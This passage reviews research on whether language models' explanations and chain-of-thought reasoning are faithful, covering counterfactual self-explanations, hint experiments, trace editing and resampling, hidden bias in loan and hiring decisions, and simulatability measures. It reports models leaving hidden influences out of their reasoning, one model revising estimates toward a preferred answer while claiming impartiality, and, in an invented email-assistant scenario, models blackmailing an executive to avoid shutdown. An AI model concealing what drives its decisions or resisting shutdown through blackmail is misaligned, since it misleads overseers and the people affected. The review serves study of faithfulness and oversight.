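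On 30 questions about social bias, average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. These are old models, and the uncertainty is large. For GPT-4o's 0.56, the 90% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.86.

Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to every version of a question to account for randomness. Their method has no matched control edits, but because the score is a correlation, a disturbance that added the same amount to every concept's effect would not change it. Edits that disturb the text by different amounts could still distort the score. They also used GPT-4o to identify the concepts and write the edits, and it sometimes made mistakes.

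The score also depends on how the tester asks for the explanation. McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, used the same measure on GPT-4.1-mini. On social-bias questions, the model scored 0.61 with a standard request to think step by step, 0.42 when it explained its answer afterwards, and 0.25 when it wrote its reasoning and then gave an answer that they evaluated separately. The test used only 20 questions and the intervals overlap, so the size of the differences is uncertain. But the results are consistent with Herrewijnen and colleagues' warning about prompts, and a score for one prompt shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

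### Changing the decision to fit the explanation

If an explanation omits something that influenced the decision, one remedy is to remove the influence. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it leaves out a factor that affected the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that didn't. Its method deals with incomplete explanations. After a model answers a question and explains its answer, a second model finds the facts that the explanation doesn't credit and deletes them from the question. The first model then answers the shorter question in a fresh session, and that answer is the final decision. In the nursing example, the second model would delete gender before the first model chose again.

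The deletion step is close to a test of sufficiency, since it leaves only the cited facts. According to Arunkumar V's summary, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe* that models' free-text explanations are mostly not sufficient for the models' own outputs.

Luo and colleagues first tried the method on factual questions, selecting those where a hint from the user, such as a remark favouring one answer, had changed the model's answer. A version of Matton and colleagues' score rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised the scores only to 0.48 and 0.57. This was an easy case because there was only one hint to find and delete.

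The gains were less consistent on the social-bias questions. Gemma's score rose from 0.62 to 0.82, but Qwen3.5-9B's barely changed, from 0.780 to 0.786. Qwen's explanations cited different facts each time it answered the same question, so the second model deleted different things on each run, and new hidden influences replaced the old ones.

The method also treats facts as separate when they may be connected. A lender could delete an applicant's postcode because the model's explanation didn't mention it, but the name of a local employer might reveal much the same information. If the explanation cited both debts and income, the model might still base the new decision on income alone, so an applicant who paid off the debts could be refused again.

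## Experiments in which the model proposes its own change

In the experiments so far, a researcher or a second model decided what to edit. The model being tested can also propose the edit itself. For example, a lender could ask the model that refused the car loan to rewrite the application into one it would have approved. The rewritten application, called a self-generated counterfactual, is more specific than a stated reason because it is a complete case that anyone can submit.

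The usual experiment has three stages:

1. The model decides a case.
2. The model rewrites the case so that it would have made a different decision.
3. The model judges the rewritten case in a new session, without seeing the earlier conversation.

The counterfactual is valid if the third stage results in the decision the rewriting was meant to produce. The exact change has to work, as it had to when Arunkumar V followed advice as written, but here the model explains its own decision rather than outside rules.

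In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) illustrate the design with a résumé. They asked Llama 2 70B whether a candidate was a good fit for a senior software engineering job, and it answered no. They then asked for an edit of five words or fewer that would make it answer yes, and the model changed the candidate's degree from biology to computer science. In a new session, it answered yes to the edited résumé.

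The new session matters because a model that can still see the request for an acceptable résumé might answer yes just to be consistent with it. The second answer would then not show how the model treats a computer science graduate who applies in the ordinary way.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the biology degree was the reason for the rejection. The reversal after the edit suggests that the decision depended on the degree, but other short edits, such as a more senior job title, might also have reversed it. The edit is also poor recourse, since the candidate would need several years to make it true.

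### Early results

Madsen and colleagues tested five open models on film reviews, two sets of reading questions and a task of judging whether one text follows from another. They compared counterfactuals with two other kinds of self-explanation. In one, the model listed the words it needed for its answer and the experimenters blanked them out, while in the other the model blanked out the words itself. An explanation of either kind passed if the model could no longer answer.

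No kind of explanation was reliable for every model and task. On film reviews, counterfactuals worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral 7B, and text the model had blanked out itself for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals were consistently valid only on film reviews, while its word lists worked only on the text-comparison task and the simpler reading questions. Checking a model's explanations on one task would therefore give an auditor little basis for trusting them on another.

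The experimenters counted only cases that the model had classified correctly. If a model misreads a favourable review as negative and the experimenter then asks it to make the review negative, the model could return almost the same text and seem to pass.

Madsen and colleagues also point out that a model might produce valid counterfactuals without knowing anything about itself. If it classifies and edits reviews as people do, it will give its edited reviews the classification it was aiming for. Asking the models what "a human" would answer instead of what "you" would answer made little difference. This is consistent with the models relying on general knowledge, but doesn't prove it.

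### Any change and the smallest change

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured whether a counterfactual works and also how far it goes beyond what was needed. They gave seven models three prediction tasks with only a few facts per case:

- whether a person earns over $50,000, from age and education
- whether a house costs over $1.5 million, from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors
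- whether a patient has heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol

Each task has between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases, and the models judged every one. The researchers could then look up a model's decision on any rewritten case and find the closest case that the model decided differently.

They measured the distance between two cases z and z′ by dividing each difference by the full range of that fact, then averaging over the p facts:

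d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ.

The excess distance is d(z, z′) − d(z, z\*), where z is the original case, z′ is the model's counterfactual and z\* is the closest case that would have worked. For example, DeepSeek-R1 70B had to change a house with 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors so that its price fell below $1.5 million. The model proposed 2,000 square feet, two bathrooms and two floors, a distance of 0.41. If the closest house that would have worked differed only in having 6,000 square feet, a distance of 0.05, the excess would be 0.36.

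Mayne and colleagues first asked the models for any change that would reverse the decision, then separately for the smallest such change. The second prompt explained how they would measure distance. The table gives averages for the seven models.

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any change:** valid | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| **Any change:** excess distance when valid | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
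| **Smallest change:** valid | 36% | 20% | 27% |
| **Smallest change:** excess distance when valid | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **Smallest change:** exactly the smallest that works | 18% | 12% | 14% |

When OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, could propose any change, 100% of its changes were valid on all three tasks. When it had to propose the smallest change, 50% were valid on income, 40% on house and 32% on heart. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest rate of any model for smallest changes, 67% on income. Most failed edits were too small to affect the decision.

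An applicant who acted on such an edit would be refused again. The model may still have named the right fact but the wrong amount, as with a cut in debt payments that stops at $1,400. Mayne and colleagues did not measure how close the failed edits came, so their results show that the models misjudge how much change is needed, but do not show that they misidentify what to change.

### Why the smallest changes fail

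An unstable threshold does not seem to explain most of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times, the model's predictions varied only in a narrow band around the threshold, and 91.4% of the failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

Trouble working out distances may explain some of the failures, but probably not those of the two DeepSeek-R1 models and o3. When the models had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given one, those without special training in reasoning were right 58% to 72% of the time. The DeepSeek-R1 models scored about 99% and o3 scored 100%, yet all three still failed at the main task most of the time.

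Mayne and colleagues suspect that the models don't try to predict their own decisions. They read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on house prices, and none explicitly addressed what the model itself would answer for the altered house. The traces relied instead on general remarks, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and often referred to the threshold of some other model.

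They then gave this model a six-step plan with instructions to propose a house, imagine seeing it in a new session, predict its own answer and adjust the proposal, and to do this for at least five houses. The model followed the plan, but validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and its predictions about itself were often wrong. Lack of effort therefore probably doesn't fully explain the low validity. However, this evidence comes from one model on one task, and a reasoning trace may leave out part of what produced the answer.

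Training may explain the weakness. Mayne and colleagues note that models learn to predict text about the world and solve problems, but are never rewarded for predicting what they would do in a separate session. In a blog post also called *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne is less sure this holds for models trained on long tasks, which might have to learn about their own abilities in order to plan.

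### Large changes that succeed

The near-perfect results for unrestricted changes are poor evidence that the models understood their own decisions. When o3 had to change a house so that it was worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more could have given that answer without knowing anything about o3.

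The answer also doesn't identify a reason. It can change all four facts at once, so any of them could have caused the flip, and it is the same for a house just below the threshold as for one far below it. Similarly, a loan applicant would learn little from hearing that they would have been approved with no debts, triple the income and 20 years in their job. The answer resembles the letter that cites every changeable fact and so passes whenever recourse exists.

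Even when a counterfactual changes only one fact, a large change doesn't show where the threshold is. Mayne gives the example of a patient with a blood pressure of 135, whom a model rates as high risk but would rate as low risk at 110 or below. A counterfactual of 80 is valid but much less informative to the doctor than 110. An invalid counterfactual could do more harm, because the doctor might prescribe drugs that lower the pressure slightly but leave the model's assessment unchanged.

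A small valid change is therefore better evidence about a reason than a large one. It still may not offer recourse, because the models in these experiments could change attributes that an applicant can't, such as age or sex.

### Larger models and more natural edits

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven models on six datasets, with and without the earlier conversation in context. They report that some models had trouble producing a counterfactual at all, and that when models did produce one, their later predictions often disagreed with it. Mayne and colleagues cite this study for the danger of leaving the first prediction in context, but they summarise earlier work, including this study, as showing that models typically produce valid counterfactuals. Both descriptions can be fair if success varies widely between models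 and tasks, as Madsen and colleagues found.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that much of the variation correlates with model size. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each model had to edit the text as little as possible to reverse its own answer. In the paper's illustration, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising".

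On film reviews, the average flip rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. On sentence pairs, it rose from 20% to 89% for Llama and from 51% to 94% for Qwen. Across all settings, the flip rate rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in model size (95% interval 9.2 to 14.7). Larger models also made more of their edits in the passages that people marked as evidence for the answer.

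The trend can't continue indefinitely, because a flip rate can't exceed 100%. It had already levelled off among the largest models, with the average flip rate falling by about one percentage point between Qwen's 32-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions. Kalyvas and colleagues also used no matched control edits, so the flip rates may overstate how faithful the explanations were.

They compared three prompts. The plain prompt contained the text and the model's earlier answer. The second continued the conversation in which the model had answered. In the third, the model had to list the words that had caused its answer, then change only some of those words. The table shows the results averaged over the ten models and two tasks.

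| | Plain prompt | Same conversation | Listing words first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Share of edits in passages that people marked | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Closeness to the original text (1 = identical) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Listing the words first made the edits smaller and closer to what people would have chosen, but in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and task, it flipped fewer answers than continuing the conversation did. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt makes explanations look better while making them less faithful. Compared with the plain prompt, however, listing the words flipped more answers in 11 of the 20 combinations. The loss was most consistent for the three largest Qwen models, which flipped fewer answers on both tasks after listing the words than with either other prompt.

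If a model edits the words that a person would pick, the edit may be plausible without being faithful. *Mind the Gap* tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. It found that their self-explanations mostly agreed with human judgement, but that the models' apparent reasoning still differed from their actual reasoning.

### Do the results conflict?

The results of Kalyvas and colleagues appear to contradict those of Mayne and colleagues. Both teams asked for minimal changes and tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, though not the same version. The model's proposed changes flipped 82% to 96% of its answers in the Kalyvas study, but only 10% to 25% in the Mayne study.

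"Minimal" means different things in the two studies. In a film review, it means changing few words, and replacing "dull" with "engaging" reverses the opinion with one. The model can make this edit without predicting how favourable a review must be before it would classify it as positive. With house prices, the smallest change has to end just past the model's own threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit stayed to the original text but did not look for the closest text that would have flipped the answer. Their successful edits may therefore go well past the threshold, like the unrestricted changes in the other study.

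The prompts also differed. Kalyvas and colleagues asked for a text that "the classifier" would label differently, which a model can write from knowledge of how people judge reviews. Mayne and colleagues asked explicitly about the model's own decision.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether size helps. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models did better, but most of the improvement came below 27 billion parameters. Mayne and colleagues, whose smallest model was that size, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The results are compatible if larger models get better at reversing the meaning of a text but remain poor at locating their own thresholds.

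A loan decision is closer to the house-price task, because debts and income are numbers and the applicant wants to know how much to change them. A model's advice on a covering letter may be more reliable than its advice on how much debt to clear.

### Newer models and repeated testing

None of these studies covers the frontier models of late 2026. The newest models Mayne and colleagues tested were o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all from early 2025. Kalyvas and colleagues published in September 2026 but used older open models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. It found that their explanations help an observer predict their behaviour, but this is an easier task than finding the smallest change that works.

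Training may help models predict how they would behave in altered cases. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to make these predictions. The models' behaviour shifted during training, and their predictions matched the new behaviour better than the fixed answers they had learned from.

The model can also run the test itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in an altered case, and lets them submit that case to a fresh copy of themselves. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an investigating model edits another model's prompt and reruns it in 5 to 15 experiments to find what causes an unexpected behaviour. Each investigation costs roughly $1 to $2. A lender could similarly resubmit the car-loan application with debt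 payments of $1,400, $1,300 and so on, and tell the applicant the first figure that leads to approval.

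## Experiments on chain-of-thought reasoning

Most of the explanations tested so far came after a decision. A chain of thought comes before it and is part of the model's input when it answers. If a lender's model writes that debts take half of the applicant's income and then refuses the loan, the sentence about debts may have helped to produce the refusal, which an explanation written afterwards can't have done.

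The model might also have refused the application no matter what reasoning it wrote first. To find out, a tester can change the facts of the case, as in the recourse test, or keep the application the same and change the trace, for example by deleting the sentence about debts.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

Turpin and colleagues showed early on, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), that a chain of thought can omit what influenced the answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added features to the prompt that favoured one answer, such as a positional pattern in the answers to the worked examples. The models' answers followed the bias, but their reasoning contained other justifications and no mention of it.

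In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. According to Young, they inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned its influence 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

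Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, for example, and others to the model itself in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. The trace acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. Across the models, the rate was 35.5% for hints about an earlier conversation, 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 79.4% for a supposedly stolen answer key.

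DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Chen and colleagues' study. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. In Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), the acknowledgement rate for traces with professor hints was 97.3% when a keyword search and a panel of models judged them, but 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same traces. Rates from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable.

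People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces in Young's study acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A refusal letter based on the final answer could omit an influence that the trace disclosed.

Newer models also leave influences out of their stated reasoning, especially when the information doesn't come directly from the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the prompt also revealed the user's politics, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. The model either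 received a plain summary of the user's politics or had to infer them from raw material, such as messages or browsing history.

The researchers then took the answers that matched the user's preference and checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the information came from a tool instead of a user message, and also less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record the decision more often. The difference for tool results matters for lending because a model that works as an agent would probably fetch the applicant's file with a tool.

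Some answers may have matched the user's by coincidence, since each question had two sides and between 43% and 58% of the answers matched. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model had not taken a firm position without the cue.

A reasoning trace can also contain a false assurance. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to estimate a quantity for which one side of a threshold was the "good" side. It often calculated a figure on the bad side, then revised its assumptions until the estimate was on the good side. Its raw reasoning almost always included a stated intention to be unbiased.

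### Changing the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changed the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model, rather than adding a hint to its input, and asked for its answer again. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, 24% of those owners had at least four, and the model had to find the share of the population with at least four. It correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The altered reasoning had changed the answer even though the question still contained the right figure.

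They also cut the reasoning short after each sentence. Having the full reasoning instead of none changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems like this one, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model already got 96% of the easiest science questions right without any reasoning, so it had little need for the trace. The trace could still be accurate, because the model may have had more than one way to reach the same answer, as with overdetermination.

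Two other edits tested whether the reasoning text helped the model through something other than its meaning. Replacing the text with dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Rewording the text made little difference, so the specific wording probably did not carry hidden information that the model used.

Larger models often relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. These models are old, but the result suggests that a trace may have little influence on decisions that are easy for the model, which may include many loan decisions.

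Success on one of these tests is weak evidence of success on the others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do better on one trace-editing test at a time. Scores on another such test improved in only 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second.

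### Editing a checklist

When researchers edit a model's free-form reasoning, it is often unclear what answer should follow. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having models fill in a structure that determines the answer. In one task, the model reads a student's chemistry answer, marks each item on a checklist true or false, and awards a point for every true item. Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true for one student and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of those items to false, but not the student's answer, the model lowered the grade to 6, as it should have.

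Three other tasks worked similarly. Models checked a claim by answering yes-or-no questions, checked a claim against a table by writing a query, or predicted a program's output by listing the values of its variables at each step. The table shows how often the two largest models' answers agreed with the structure they had written, and how often they also agreed with the edited version.

| | Llama-3.1 70B: before the edit | Llama-3.1 70B: before and after | Qwen3-235B: before the edit | Qwen3-235B: before and after |
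|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 70% | 64% | 83% | 70% |
| Checking claims with questions | 81% | 59% | 45% | 10% |
| Checking claims against tables | 47% | 35% | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting a program's output | 60% | 43% | 74% | 16% |

Qwen's results on the programming task show why agreement between a trace and an answer is poor evidence that the trace produced the answer. Its answers usually agreed with its own list of values, but they seldom followed the list after the researchers changed it. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models work out the output directly from the program. The researchers had switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the result may not apply to models that reason at length.

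The models also tended to follow edits that made a correct structure wrong more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. So if a reviewer corrects one entry in a lender's checklist after an applicant complains, the reviewer can't assume that the model will change its decision to match.

Telling models to trust the edited structure above all else had mixed results. The share of cases in which Qwen-3 8B agreed with the structure both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% in grading, but fell from 31% to 21% in checking claims with questions. Having the model pass the structure to a program that calculated the answer worked more reliably. In most settings, this reduced the gap between the "before" and "before and after" figures to less than 3 points. Mistakes in calculation probably caused part of the original gap. A lender could likewise have a program decide from the completed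 checklist, but the model would still fill in the checklist, and a hidden influence could affect which boxes it ticked.

### Resampling the trace

A researcher's edit to a reasoning trace may be text the model would never have written, and the model may ignore or correct it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) instead have the model repeatedly regenerate the trace from a chosen sentence onward. They compare the continuations that express the sentence's idea with those that don't. If the idea returns later in a continuation, they cut the trace there and resample until the idea no longer appears.

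Macar and colleagues used this method to test a stated reason for blackmail. In an invented scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some traces that led to blackmail included statements that the model's survival took precedence over ethics. These statements were easy to remove, and removing them barely changed what the model did. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. The written reason did little to cause the action, but the researchers don't regard this as proof that self-preservation played no part inside the models.

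They also inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences, and sentences copied from other traces, had effects close to zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had larger effects and sometimes prevented blackmail entirely. Experiments with handwritten edits may therefore understate how much a trace matters.

Resampling can also show how an unmentioned hint works. Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions on which a professor's hint had made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each, they found a trace that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, supplied only the first sentence of the trace, and had the model complete it 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three,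 and so on.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning" because the trace is real reasoning that the hint has biased, with no single false sentence to find.

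A candidate's name can have a similar effect. The team asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using the same résumé under names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Sentences that described a candidate as overqualified pushed the model towards rejection. Sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common for Black women than for white men, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.25). A statistical analysis attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect to differences in which sentences appeared. The pattern was significant for five of the eight résumés. A candidate's name can therefore lead the model to write a sentence such as "this candidate is overqualified", which then affects its decision.

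### Influences that the recourse test misses

The recourse test can show that a trace cites an irrelevant fact, but it can't by itself reveal an influence the trace leaves out.

Suppose a language model decides on car loans, and a branch manager has left a note in the file advising caution about this applicant. The applicant's debts take 45% of their income. The model refuses, and its trace says that 45% is too high and doesn't mention the note. These are the decisions it would make in four versions of the case:

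| | Note in the file | No note |
|---|---|---|
| **Debts at 45% of income** | Refuse | Approve |
| **Debts at 30% of income** | Approve | Approve |

If a tester lowers the debts to 30% and changes nothing else, the system approves the loan, so the stated reason passes the test. But the applicant would also have got the loan with the original debts if the note had been absent. The debts and the note are each necessary for the rejection, and together they form the only sufficient reason for it, but the trace mentions only the debts.

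More careful testing of the debts would not reveal the note's influence. Adding an irrelevant sentence as a matched control would leave the refusal in place, which would strengthen the case for the stated reason. Suppose the model's limit is 40% with a note and 50% without one. Trying many levels of debt would reveal the 40% limit, but someone would have to think of removing the note to discover that other applicants face a limit of 50%.

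Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found a similar pattern in loan decisions by Claude Sonnet 4. In one pair of applications with identical finances, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision. The model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, and it cited religion in neither. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, it cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time.

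Their method automates the search for such influences. A language model reads a small sample of applications and suggests attributes that might matter. For each attribute, a program creates two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes it, and uses McNemar's test to check whether decisions shift in one direction. The method reports the attribute only if the tested model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decisions differ.

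The search found unmentioned effects of gender and race in seven models and three kinds of decision (hiring, loans and university admissions). It also found less obvious effects. For example, two Gemma models approved loan applications 3 to 4 points more often when they were written in a formal tone. When the researchers instructed a model to apply a secret bias, the search found the bias 85% of the time.

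The search can miss influences that no one proposes, and rewriting an application may change more than the intended attribute. The search also counts a model's denial that an attribute mattered as a mention of that attribute, so it could miss a real influence that the model denies. In loan cases, for instance, Grok 4.1 Fast described applicants' demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting".

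In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) instead train a small component to alter a model's internal signals so that the model behaves as if the prompt had been different. They use this to locate where an unacknowledged suggestion has its effect. But they need access to the model's internals and have to know which suggestion to study.

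### Incomplete traces as evidence

A trace that omits one influence may still describe the others accurately. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that tests with hints don't distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, since a short text can't describe everything that happens inside a model. In their version of the test, at least 80% of the traces from three small models left out a hint that had changed the answer. They then examined whether those traces had still influenced the answer.

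They separated the effect of the hint into two routes. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with the hint. The model writes trace c for the first and trace cₕ for the second, and pₕ is the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = average of pₕ(xₕ, c) − pₕ(x, c)

indirect effect = average of pₕ(x, cₕ) − pₕ(x, c).

The direct effect is the effect of adding the hint while keeping the original trace. The indirect effect is the effect of leaving the hint out but supplying the trace the model wrote when it had the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention the professor. The written reasoning therefore carried part of the hint's influence, which agrees with Macar and colleagues' results.

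In the car-loan case, this would mean that the sentence about high debts helped cause the refusal, even though the note had prompted it. That is good evidence that the trace affected the decision, but the applicant or an auditor wouldn't learn about the note from it.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked the same question repeatedly. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one trace mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference to how often these three models mentioned hints hidden in data tags or in the marking of example answers. An auditor might therefore discover some omitted influences by rerunning a case and reading many traces, but an applicant usually receives only one explanation. The exact rates are doubtful, because only 36% of the traces that the judging model marked as mentioning a hint actually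 mentioned one, and it found only 31% of the traces that did.

Gema and colleagues tested directly how much reasoning traces help in detecting hidden influences. They had two language models try to detect when an answer had adopted the user's preference, with and without the trace. The trace helped GPT-4o-mini wherever the preference had appeared, but it detectably helped GPT-5.6-Luna only when the preference was in the user's message, not when it had come from a tool.

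## Studies of readers who predict or act on explanations

Applicants have to work out what a stated reason implies before they can test it. Someone told that their debts were too high for a car loan has to judge whether the lender would approve the same application with lower debts, and then find a way to lower them. Researchers have studied these steps separately. In some experiments, readers use an explanation to predict a model's decision on a changed case. In others, people use the explanation of a refusal to plan a new application.

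### Predicting the decision on a changed case

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps a reader predict what a model will do on related inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an explanation that misleads the reader. GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. The explanation was true of Morocco, and a reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca too, but it said the opposite.

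To measure this, let h(x′) be the answer that a reader of the explanation expects the model to give to a changed question x′, and let o(x′) be the model's actual answer. C is the set of changed questions to which the explanation implies some answer. Then

precision = (number of questions in C for which h(x′) = o(x′)) / (number of questions in C).

A second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in C. It is low if an explanation helps only with near-copies of the original question.

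Chen and colleagues measured the precision of explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, meaning how often the answers an explanation implies for related questions match the model's actual answers. For yes-or-no questions that require several facts, language models wrote ten variations of the question per explanation, and three crowd workers judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each. Precision was about 80%, so a reader who trusted the explanations would mispredict about one answer in five. Reasoning written before the answer was not substantially more precise than explanations written afterwards. Precision was also unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument for excluding human approval from tests of faithfulness.

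Chen and colleagues regard 80% as low, but whether it is low depends on how well readers could have predicted the answers without the explanation, which the researchers didn't measure. They did check that the measure can detect a very bad explanation. When they made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

Later studies have readers predict twice, without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ is their accuracy without it and A₁ their accuracy with it, then

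simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured it for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered questions about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and explained their answers. Five language models acted as readers and predicted the 18 models' answers for 7,000 related cases.

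Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised the readers' accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%, which is 28% of the possible improvement (the normalised gain). Every model's explanations helped, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. Perfect prediction is impossible when a model answers the same case differently on different runs, but this explains only part of the shortfall. A reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every case would have had a normalised gain of 78%, whereas readers who saw its explanations had a gain of 36%.

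These are averages, and some explanations misled readers. For 6% to 15% of predictions, depending on the model, all five readers were wrong despite having the explanation, though some of them might have been wrong without it too. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved into the men.

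The recourse test would not have revealed this, because gender did not appear in the explanation. In a summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues give a similar example from hiring. Given a model's explanation that it ignores gender, an observer will predict the same decision for an applicant of a different gender, and can then check whether the model makes that decision. Prediction tests can therefore detect some influences that an explanation omits, if the changed cases vary them.

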